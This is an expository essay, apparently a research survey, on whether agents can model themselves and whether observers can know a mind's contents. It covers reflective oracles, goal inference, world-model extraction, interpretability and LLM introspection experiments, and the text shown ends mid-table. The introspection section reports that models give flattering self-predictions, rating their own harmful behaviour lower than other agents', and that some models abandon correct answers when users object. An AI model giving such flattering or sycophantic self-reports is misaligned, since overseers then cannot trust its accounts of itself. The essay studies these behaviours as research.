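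The step from the theorem to the conclusion about testing is weaker. Suppose the camera software takes in 20 bits, so it has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and outputs "door" or "no door". A supervisor that has seen a thousand of those inputs can't know the software's complete behaviour. But if its model predicts "door" for an input and the software outputs "no door", the supervisor learns that its model is wrong. The supervisor can therefore find mistakes in its model, which is what most people mean by testing a model, even though the theorem rules out confirming that the model is complete.

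Robots already test and use incomplete models of their own bodies. A four-legged robot from 2006 discarded self-models whose predictions failed, and it learned to walk without ever having a complete one.

The supervisor could also do better if an engineer gave it a copy of the camera software. Fields and colleagues reply with Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can work out what every program does from its code. But the theorem is about methods that must work for all programs, with no limit on their inputs. If the camera software always finishes and keeps no memory of earlier images, the supervisor can build a full table of the software's behaviour by running its copy on all 1,048,576 inputs, which might take a few seconds.

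An agent given a copy of its own software would still have to trust that the copy matched the software actually running, which a fault could have altered. It would also need someone outside to provide the copy. Fields and colleagues allow for outside help of this kind, since they accept that a system can learn a self-model under supervision from its environment. They also state that their theorem doesn't rule out systems having self-models or using them to influence their own parts.

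### What an incomplete self-model can do

These proofs all concern self-models that must be complete or infallible, and few agents need such a model. Suppose a robot has a gigabyte of memory. The number of states that memory could be in has more than two billion digits, and the robot will never have a model that distinguishes them all. But it needs only a few bytes to store the fact that its laser fails to detect nine out of ten glass doors, and using that fact may prevent most of its collisions.

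The proofs don't show that the part missing from a self-model matters. Wolpert and Garrabrant each construct a special case in which the agent's answer or action is the opposite of what it predicts. An agent might go for years without meeting such a case. The burglar-alarm program was wrong simply because nobody had given it the hypothesis that wind could disturb its sensor. In practice, missing concepts and evidence probably limit self-models much sooner than any proven limit does.

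The special cases become more common when agents have to predict each other. A goalkeeper wants to dive towards the ball, and the player taking the penalty wants to shoot the other way. Each tries to predict the other, and whatever either of them settles on gives the other a reason to change. As with the red lamp, no definite prediction stays true once both have acted on it, but a probabilistic prediction can. If the two sides of the goal are equally good, each player can choose a side at random, expect the other to do the same, and have no reason to change.

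### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano turned this idea into a general method in 2015. They described an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could. The questions are about programs that may use random numbers and may also consult the oracle. Each question asks whether a program prints 1 with a probability greater than some number p. For programs that always finish, the oracle follows these rules:

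- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may choose its answer at random.

The last rule lets the oracle deal with questions like the one about the red lamp. For example, a contrary program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will print 1 with a probability greater than ½, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program prints 1 with probability 1 − q.

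If 1 − q were greater than ½, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, so q would be 1. But then 1 − q would be 0, which is not greater than ½. If 1 − q were less than ½, the oracle would have to answer no every time, so q would be 0 and 1 − q would be 1, which is not less than ½. So q must be exactly ½. The program then prints 1 half the time, and the oracle's random answers follow its rules.

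Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that an oracle exists that follows the rules for all such programs at once. They called it reflective because it can answer questions about programs that use it. Their result doesn't contradict Wolpert's, because the oracle offers no guarantee about which number the contrary program will print on a given occasion. The program can model its own probabilities perfectly and still be unable to predict its next output.

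No ordinary program can do everything a reflective oracle does. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a program can approximate one by making a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right values, but there is no general way to tell when they have settled. Reflective oracles show that consistent self-prediction is possible in principle, but they don't provide a practical way to achieve it.

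### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) uses reflective oracles to design an ideal agent that treats itself as part of the world. A standard Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment and decides separately what to do. The paper's "embedded Bayesian agent" has hypotheses about whole universes, and each hypothesis describes both the environment and the agent. It therefore predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and learns about itself by observing what it does.

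Such an agent learns to predict correctly if its hypothesis space contains the true universe, a condition called a "grain of truth". The burglar-alarm program that could consider only burglars didn't meet this condition. The condition is even harder to meet for an agent whose hypotheses have to include the agent itself. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every computable environment. But AIXI isn't computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among its hypotheses.

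The reflective oracle solves this problem. The hypotheses now include universes whose programs can consult the oracle, and an agent built with the oracle is such a program. Meulemans and colleagues show that the hypothesis space then contains the true universe, including the agent. Several such agents can form consistent predictions of one another, even though each is predicting agents that are predicting it.

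The self-model also changes how these agents behave. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other copy does, so defecting is the rational choice in standard game theory. An embedded agent that knows it is playing a copy of itself can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. It then expects 3 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates.

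Decision theorists have long disputed whether this is rational. Meulemans and colleagues defend it on the grounds that similar agents tend to behave alike, because they may share a designer or have found the same solution to a problem. Their agents also give a higher prior probability to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents, so the agents expect some similarity from the start.

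These agents avoid Garrabrant's conflict because they start out uncertain about what they will do. They have to learn about their own behaviour from evidence, as they do about everything else. They may learn only about situations they encounter. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents come close to a state in which each does what is best *according to its own beliefs*, and an agent may keep a false belief about what would happen if it took an action it never tries.

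The theory describes an ideal that no computer could run, but Meulemans and colleagues think current AI agents built on large pretrained models resemble it, because they also predict actions and percepts together. This similarity in what the agents predict doesn't show that a current agent has a model of how it interprets its percepts. A system can predict its next action quite well from its past actions, just as a doctor's colleague can predict what she will prescribe without ever having asked for her reasons.

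## How much can be known of what another mind contains

Behaviour, representation and experience are separate things to know about another mind, and someone can know a lot about one and very little about the others. A colleague who can predict a doctor's prescriptions may still not know what she believes about her patients' lungs, or what it is like for her to hear a crackle through a stethoscope.

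Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that experience is especially hard to know from outside. A bat finds insects by shrieking and listening for the echoes. A zoologist might learn exactly how the bat's brain works out the distance to a moth, and predict every turn the bat makes, but according to Nagel she still wouldn't know what it is like for the bat to perceive the moth. If she imagined hanging upside down and catching insects in her mouth, she would learn at most what it would be like for *her* to behave like a bat. Some philosophers reply that once she knows everything the bat's brain does, there is nothing left to find out. Either way, she can learn that the bat represents the moth's distance and speed, and representation is what matters for epistemological access.

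### A box with one button

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore considered an investigator who can press a machine's buttons and read its display but can't look inside. Moore proved that however many tests she makes, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in a later test.

Suppose the box has one button, and the display has shown 0 after each of a hundred presses. The box may always show 0, or it may count the presses and show 1 on the 101st. If she presses again and sees another 0, she rules out a box that first shows 1 on the 101st press, but not one that first shows it on the 102nd.

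She can conclude more if she knows something about the inside of the box. Each press moves the box from one internal state to the next, and the display depends only on the state. If the box has at most 100 states, a hundred zeros prove that it will always show 0, because by then it has either passed through every state or begun to repeat itself. A box that first shows 1 on the 101st press must have at least 101 states.

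Moore showed that knowing a limit on the number of states also helps with more complicated machines, provided the investigator can get the machine from any state to any other. In practice, this may not help much. A two-button lock that opens only after the right ten presses in a row needs 11 states but has 1,024 possible codes. A brain or a large neural network has so many possible states that knowing the limit would be almost useless.

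Even if an observer could test a box forever, she would learn only how it responds to button presses. One box might have a single state that shows 0, while another alternates between two states that both show 0. She could not tell them apart by any sequence of presses, although different things happen inside them.

### Pictures or descriptions

In the 1970s, psychologists argued about a difference of this kind. Some thought a person imagining a letter has something like a picture in her head, and others something more like a description. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, which Luger cites, argued that behavioural experiments could never settle the question.

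One famous experiment seemed to support the idea of mental pictures. Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people a tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. People generally took longer the further the letter was from upright, as if they were turning a picture in their heads.

Anderson sketched two models that would both behave this way. The picture model stores the letter as a grid of 1s and 0s, turns the grid by a small angle at each step, and compares the upright result with a stored letter. The description model stores a list of the letter's lines, with their lengths and angles, and the angle of the whole letter, which it changes slightly at each step. If a step turns the letter by 10 degrees and takes 20 milliseconds, both models need 180 milliseconds for a letter tilted by 90 degrees.

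The argument is general. A theory of this sort has an encoding process E, which turns a stimulus s into a representation, a process T, which turns one representation into another, and a decoding process D, which turns a representation into a response. Suppose that f converts every picture into a different description, and f⁻¹ converts the description back. Then a rival theory that uses descriptions can have these processes, where x is any description:

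- E*(s) = f(E(s))
- T*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))
- D*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))

When the processes run in turn, each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, so the rival always gives the same response as the original.

This works only if the conversion preserves every distinction. A description that recorded "the letter R" without its tilt couldn't imitate the grid. The rival must also convert quickly enough to match people's reaction times, and Anderson simply assumed that its machinery could run faster. The recipe is also suspicious because f⁻¹ turns the description back into a picture, so a mind that followed it literally would be using pictures after all. Anderson answered that real cases usually allow a shortcut, such as changing the angle directly.

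### Replies to Anderson

Hayes-Roth (1978) objected in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions. He listed five fallacies, including assuming that an invertible function like f connects the states of rival theories, and giving a propositional model equal credibility because it can account for data that support images. The objection about f seems fair, because theories of imagery often differ on which details the mind keeps, and these differences can lead to different predictions about the mistakes people make.

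Although Zenon Pylyshyn was a leading opponent of mental pictures, he objected to Anderson's description model in 1979, replying that imitating a theory's predictions isn't the same as explaining the data. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* notes that if two programs produce the same behaviour, any evidence favouring one must bear indirectly on the states between input and output. Pylyshyn thought the main evidence of this kind was "relative complexity evidence", which concerns how much harder a mind finds one problem than another.

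A child might work out 6 × 9 by adding nine six times, or remember the answer from a table. Repeated addition should take longer for 8 × 9 than for 3 × 9, but looking up either answer should take about the same time. If her times grow steadily with the number of additions, she is probably adding. A lookup table with built-in delays could produce the same times, but someone would have to choose each delay to fit the data, whereas repeated addition predicts the pattern.

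The investigator still has to know which operations are basic for the child. If her brain could add six nines in one step, the times would support a different conclusion. Pylyshyn proposed that basic operations are those that don't change with what a person believes or wants, which gives investigators a way to test for them.

These replies weaken Anderson's conclusion more than his mathematics. He accepted that parsimony, which he called "an unfortunately subjective concept", might favour one theory. He also pointed out that an experiment that refutes a model refutes every model that mimics its behaviour. Behavioural evidence can therefore rule out a great many theories, but it tests a representation only together with the process that uses it.

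### Goals and mistakes

The same trade-off arises between what an agent wants and how well it pursues it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that any behaviour fits many combinations of goals and planning methods. Suppose the doctor prescribes antibiotics every time she hears a crackle, and an observer wants to know why. Each row of the table would produce the same prescriptions.

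| What she wants | How she plans | What would help her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy patients | Sensibly, but she overestimates pneumonia | Better estimates |
| To prescribe after every crackle | Perfectly | Plenty of antibiotics |
| To avoid prescribing after a crackle | She always picks the worst action for her goal | Someone to stop her |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed rule | Nothing |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity doesn't single out the top row, though most people would choose it, perhaps because it seems the simplest. A program that generates her behaviour from a goal and a planning method can't be much shorter than the shortest program that generates the behaviour directly. The strange explanations come close to that minimum. For the second row, a programmer writes down the behaviour, then needs only a few extra lines for a goal that rewards whatever the behaviour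 is and a planner that maximises the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the top row is probably more complicated because it has to separate her wishes from her errors.

Behaviour alone doesn't reveal an agent's goals, so programs that infer them must also assume something about the agent, often that it is roughly rational. In work by Chris Baker and colleagues, a hungry student walks past one food truck, looks round a corner, sees a second truck, and goes back to the first. The program infers that he wanted food from a third truck and thought that truck might be round the corner. It has to infer the belief and the desire together, because neither alone explains his route.

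Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad (2022), in *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind*, object that Baker's model leaves out emotions, personality and biases. They built a model that includes all three and fitted it to 15 people. They report precise estimates of each participant's state of mind and behaviour. But they had already decided how the parts of the model could affect each other, for instance that personality could strengthen an emotion but not cause one by itself. Good predictions show that this structure is useful for a robot that helps people, but other structures might have predicted as well.

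The observer could also ask the doctor what she wants. Her answer would be useful evidence, but it would be more behaviour for him to interpret.

Willard Van Orman Quine thought that meaning was indeterminate even with unlimited behavioural evidence. In *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs by. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't settle it, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Nor does asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because the linguist first has to translate "the same as". Quine held that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still contradict each other. He also made the stronger claim that there would then be no fact about which manual is right. Noam Chomsky replied that this is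 normal in science, where evidence never rules out every rival theory. That reply seems right for the contents of a brain or a computer, where there may be further facts inside.

### Working out a world model from choices

An investigator who already knows an agent's goals, and knows that it achieves them well, can learn a surprising amount about it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an investigator can extract this model from the agent's choices. The investigator sets the goals herself, so she avoids the ambiguity of inferring them.

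The proof makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states. It is possible to get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between them don't change over time.
- The agent has at least two actions, always knows which state it is in, and doesn't choose at random.
- The agent can pursue goals of up to n steps, including goals that it can achieve in more than one way. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

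The agent's failure rate, δ, is relative to the best possible agent's performance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

Suppose a robot has to deal with a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes. To find out what the robot has learned about the door, the investigator proceeds as follows:

1. She picks a number r and gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left and then push the door ten times, and it succeeds if the door opens at most r times. Or it can turn right and then push ten times, and it succeeds if the door opens more than r times.
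2. She records only which way it turns.
3. She repeats this for every r from 0 to 10 and notes where the robot switches from right to left.

When r is 6, turning right is better, because the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times. When r is 7, turning left is better, because the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times. The switch at 7 suggests that the door opens about 70% of the time. This estimate can't be very precise, since a perfect robot would switch at 7 for any probability between about 65% and 74%. More pushes would narrow the range.

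For a probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals of 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate needs goals of 101 steps for the same guarantee. To lower this limit to 0.01, even a perfect agent needs goals of 5,001 steps. The bound is poor for rare events. If P is 0.001, the limit for a perfect agent at 51 steps is about 0.006, six times the probability itself.

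An agent interested only in what happens next doesn't need such a model. A robot choosing between two doors only needs to know which is more likely to open. It makes the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that no method can usefully narrow down the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

Their result improves on a well-known 1970 claim by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But as Richens and colleagues point out, the 1970 theorem counts a policy as a model even if it chooses the same action in every state, such as keeping a heater always on.

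Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. So the method may work on agents that fall well short of the theorem's standard, although 20 states is very few.

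Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the proof to agents that choose at random, as long as the failure rate δ is less than one half. At one half, the robot could toss a coin to decide which way to turn, and the investigator would learn nothing about the door.

### What the extracted model leaves open

Cifuentes also dropped the assumption that the agent always knows which state it is in, and the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the test goals have no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it happens to push the door often enough. Only its first turn matters, and to get that right it must somehow have learned how often the door opens. It may achieve the goal without detecting that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent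 also had to be quick.

This depends on the agent having goals that concern the world itself. An agent whose goals concern only its observations can achieve them perfectly without knowing the world behind them. For example, an alarm program that has to call the police *when there is a burglar* needs to know how rings relate to burglars, but one that has to call *when the alarm rings* doesn't need to know anything about burglars. Competence can therefore show that an agent has learned to predict its percepts without showing that it interprets them.

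The extracted model also does not reveal the format in which information is stored. The robot might store the door's 70% as a number, a picture or a pattern across a million connections, and all of Anderson's imitators would switch from right to left at the same r. The method recovers only the information these representations have in common.

Some causal facts are missing too. If a pump's pressure and flow always change in the same time step, the same probabilities can fit a world in which pressure drives flow and one in which flow drives pressure. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can plan perfectly for every goal without knowing which drives which, though it would need to know this if someone altered the pump.

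The theorem concerns the actual environment, and an agent may be wrong about it. If the investigator assumes instead that the agent acts almost perfectly *according to its own model*, she can use the same questions to recover that model, including its errors. A robot that believed the door opened only 40% of the time would switch at 4. But this assumes that the agent has a model, whereas the original theorem proved it.

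Finally, an investigator may be able to extract a model that the agent itself can't use. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or support deeper claims about what it knows. Whether such an agent "has" a world model depends partly on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. If a world model has to be something the agent can use to make predictions, the theorem doesn't quite show that the agent has one. The robot could perhaps make predictions by asking itself the investigator's questions and noting which way it would turn, but the proof doesn't imply that it can.

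### Opening the system

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in 1976 that neither machines nor programs are black boxes, because people design them and can look inside. Anderson made a similar exception to his own argument. He thought the dispute would probably end if someone could watch the brain working on pictures or on propositions, but he doubted that anyone would manage it soon.

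Brain scans in the 1990s showed that imagining an object can activate areas of the visual cortex that are laid out like a map of the visual field. Stephen Kosslyn and others who held that mental images work like pictures took this as strong support. Pylyshyn replied that the layout of an area doesn't show that the mind uses it as a picture. The scans revealed part of the machinery but didn't settle the disagreement about what it represented.

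Neural networks are easier to inspect than brains because researchers can record and change every number in them. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, its predicted moves changed to fit the new position.

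To read the board position from the network, Li and colleagues trained a second program called a probe. Richens and colleagues warn that a powerful probe might compute things the network itself never represents, which makes it hard to say whether the world model is in the network, the probe or both. Li's probes were trained to detect black and white pieces and had to be fairly complicated. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg later found that a much simpler probe could detect "my pieces" and "my opponent's pieces". Either description can be converted into the other if one knows whose turn it is, but the second is probably closer to how the network represents the board.

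### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm a neural network has learned. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual tests would pick out a single algorithm. They used networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and had learned to output 1 when exactly one input was 1.

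There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only A is 1 or only B is 1. The table shows that the intermediate steps differ but the outputs are the same.

| A | B | At least one? | Both? | Only A? | Only B? | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes | 1 |
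| 1 | 0 | Yes | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0 |

A researcher can test such an explanation by swapping activity between runs. Suppose she thinks that one neuron represents whether both inputs are 1. She gives the network the inputs 0 and 1, but sets that neuron to the value it has when both inputs are 1. If she is right, the output should change from 1 to 0, as if both inputs were 1. An explanation passes perfectly if it correctly predicts the effect of every swap.

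Méloux and colleagues tried just two algorithms this way and found 159 perfect matches in the same network, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the other direction, first looking for parts of the network that could do the whole job alone. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

When the networks' hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

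These totals make the disagreement look larger than it is. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so some of the thousands differ only in location. But location doesn't account for the matches for two different algorithms. A greater uncertainty is whether the problem is as bad in large language models, which differ greatly from these tiny networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that it might not be, but they want anyone who thinks so to explain why it would disappear.

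### Does it matter if there are several explanations?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is useful. They cite a dispute over interventions like the swaps above. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an intervention can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, and so give a false picture of how the network works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanations still let researchers predict and control the network. Prediction and control may be enough for an engineer who wants to stop a network making a certain mistake, but they are less satisfying for someone who wants to know how the network interprets its inputs, because a dormant pathway plays no part in that.

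A researcher could also apply a stricter test, requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network or justify leaving it out. Later work suggests that she also has to restrict how she matches neurons to steps in an algorithm. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. In one experiment they found a perfect match with a language model whose connections were still random and which couldn't do the task at all. The mapping itself produced the match, much as f does in Anderson's argument.

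Restricting the matching to simple forms avoids this, but only if networks represent things simply. The Othello network did, though researchers could see this only once they knew what to look for. The methods can also be unstable in larger models. Méloux's group reported later in 2025 that a leading method for finding circuits in language models could give quite different circuits when they resampled the examples or changed its settings.

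Researchers can still learn a lot from what the surviving explanations agree on. If the network compares its two inputs in every explanation that passes the tests, then it does compare them, even if nobody can say in which order. Researchers can also use disagreements between the explanations to choose the next experiment, as the four-legged robot did with its simulated bodies.

The problem does not become easier just because a system is studying itself. A network that could inspect all of its own connections would have the same evidence as Méloux and colleagues. If it applied the same tests, it would find the same thousands of explanations and would need some other kind of evidence to tell which of them described what it was doing.

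## Whether language models can report their own processing

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text, and in much of that text people describe what they think and why. A model can therefore give a convincing account of its own processing whether or not the account is true. To check the account, researchers have to compare it with something they can measure, such as the model's later behaviour or its activations, the numbers the network computes between reading its input and choosing its next word.

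The latest results vary with what the model is asked to report. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that asking a model how it would behave was no more informative than asking it how AI agents in general would behave. In other 2026 experiments, models could often detect that a researcher had altered their activations. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

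### Two tests for introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They applied this test to two reports by Google's Gemini models.

For the first report, Comșa and Shanahan asked a model to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model reported that it had brainstormed, pictured a savanna and read the poem aloud several times, though it had no means of reading anything aloud. They concluded that the report most likely imitated what human writers say about their work, so it fails the test.

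The other report was about the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words. Users can set the temperature for each conversation, and the model can't read the setting directly. Comșa and Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. It wrote that elephants are the largest land animals when the temperature was low, and about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love when it was high, and it judged the setting correctly both times. The report passes their test because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report. Comșa and Shanahan accept that the model's judgement isn't always accurate, and leave it to others to measure how often it is right.

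Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this test is too easy. Suppose someone takes a feverish man's temperature while he sleeps and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he then says he has a fever, his report is accurate and his fever caused it, but most people wouldn't call that introspection. They count a process as introspection only if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less.

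The temperature report fails this stricter test. Song and colleagues asked four models to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its sentences, and they did no better than chance at either.

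The right test depends on the purpose. The doctor who counted her X-rays passes the first test, which requires a causal link, but fails the second, because a colleague could have discovered her habit just as easily. She still learned something true about herself, so a causal link may be enough for epistemological access. The stricter test matters more to someone who hopes to learn about a model by asking it instead of examining it.

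When a model reports on its own processing, it can be hard to rule out that it is working from its input alone. In one kind of experiment, researchers compute a label for each sentence from the model's own activations, show the model some labelled sentences, and ask it to label new ones. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that simple classifiers trained on only the input did as well as the model, so its performance does not require access to the activations. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always giving the most common label.

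Singh and colleagues also require that the report come from a representation of the system's own state. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a threshold. The rule could be very reliable, and an outsider who saw only the text couldn't match its reliability. But the rule wouldn't meet the requirement because, like a thermostat with a warning light, it wouldn't model anything.

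### Predicting one's own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar gave 12 models nine behavioural tests. One test measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. A model with good self-knowledge could predict in which subjects it does this most often. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with the measured rates, averaged over models and tests. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

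| Who predicts, and from what | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model about itself, from its own record on other cases | 0.19 |
| A different model, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from the exact test questions | 0.28 |
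| The average of what other models predict about themselves, from the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The averages in the last two rows have an advantage, because averaging cancels some of the errors of individual models. A fairer comparison is between how well a single model's answers match its own behaviour and how well they match other models' behaviour. When the models saw the exact questions, their answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

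The results were poor even though there was something for the models to know. On tests of whether agents followed a policy, as much as 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model. The three frontier models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, didn't do detectably better than the smaller ones, though the data can't rule out a small improvement.

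Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about AI assistants. Naming the model itself in a question mainly made its answer more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rate to be about 15 percentage points lower than that of an AI agent in general. So a model's claim that it would not do something is little evidence about that particular model.

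They also suggest why a model may have trouble learning its habits by looking inward. It computes its answer to a prompt in one pass through the network, so that pass contains information about the answer. But no single pass represents how often the model gives way across hundreds of prompts.

Models have done better at predicting single answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict details of their response to a given prompt, such as its second character, without first writing the response. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

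To test for privileged access, Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o to predict Llama's behaviour, using the same facts about Llama and the same number of examples. Although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model, Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately on new sets of prompts. In another experiment, they changed a model's behaviour through further training, and its predictions about itself shifted to match. The models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as stories.

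A general theory of AI behaviour doesn't easily explain Llama's advantage, since GPT-4o presumably had such a theory too, along with thousands of facts about Llama. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate itself, working out its full response internally and then outputting only the second character. This would be a kind of privileged access, but a model could predict its answer this way without any access to what caused it.

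A language model's statements may fit its own behaviour best even if it has no access to its own states, because any model resembles itself more than it resembles other models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise this possibility in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, and their experiment controls for it.

They started from pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A language model assigns a probability P to any sentence, so researchers can measure directly how strongly it favours the first sentence, S₁, over the second, S₂:

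ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also asked each model in words which sentence was better, and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If a model can introspect, its answers should fit its own ΔDirect better than that of a nearly identical model. Some of the 21 models differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

The models mostly answered the grammar questions correctly, but the correlation between a model's answers and its own ΔDirect never exceeded 0.25 and was no higher than the similarity between models would predict. A second experiment, on which word should come next, gave the same result. A model can apparently learn English well enough to answer grammar questions without using the probabilities it writes with. However, these models received no special training, and the models in *Looking Inward* also did poorly before training.

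Some results from 2026 are more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of an answer helps to predict its other behaviour. In every model family studied, a model's own explanations helped more than those of models from other families that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Part of this advantage could come from similarity, because a model's explanations may share the quirks of its answers. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that frontier models have privileged access to how they will respond, though this ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks.

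Training a model to describe itself can also change how it behaves. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models learned to predict some of that behaviour, but their behaviour also shifted, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before training. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a better outcome from a different kind of training, in which models learned from a fixed set of explanations. Their later explanations fitted their changed behaviour better than the training examples did, which is hard to explain by memorised facts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their answers. The training also improved their predictions on a different kind of test, but the paper does not claim that the models do this by introspection.

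### Planting a concept in the activations

Researchers can control an internal state directly instead of waiting for one to occur. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models of 2025:

1. Record the model's activations as it reads "Tell me about bread", then subtract its average activations for other words. The difference, v, represents bread.
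2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into it, and ask whether it detects one.
3. While it reads the question and answers, replace the activations h in one layer of the network with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the injection.
4. Repeat the question without an injection, to find out how often the model raises a false alarm.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success if the model reported detecting an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The injections didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

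Two 2026 studies found the effect in models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The figures for both models come from whichever layer gave the highest rate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the parts of the smaller Gemma 3 27B that produce the effect.

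| Model | Detected an injection | Detected and named it | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
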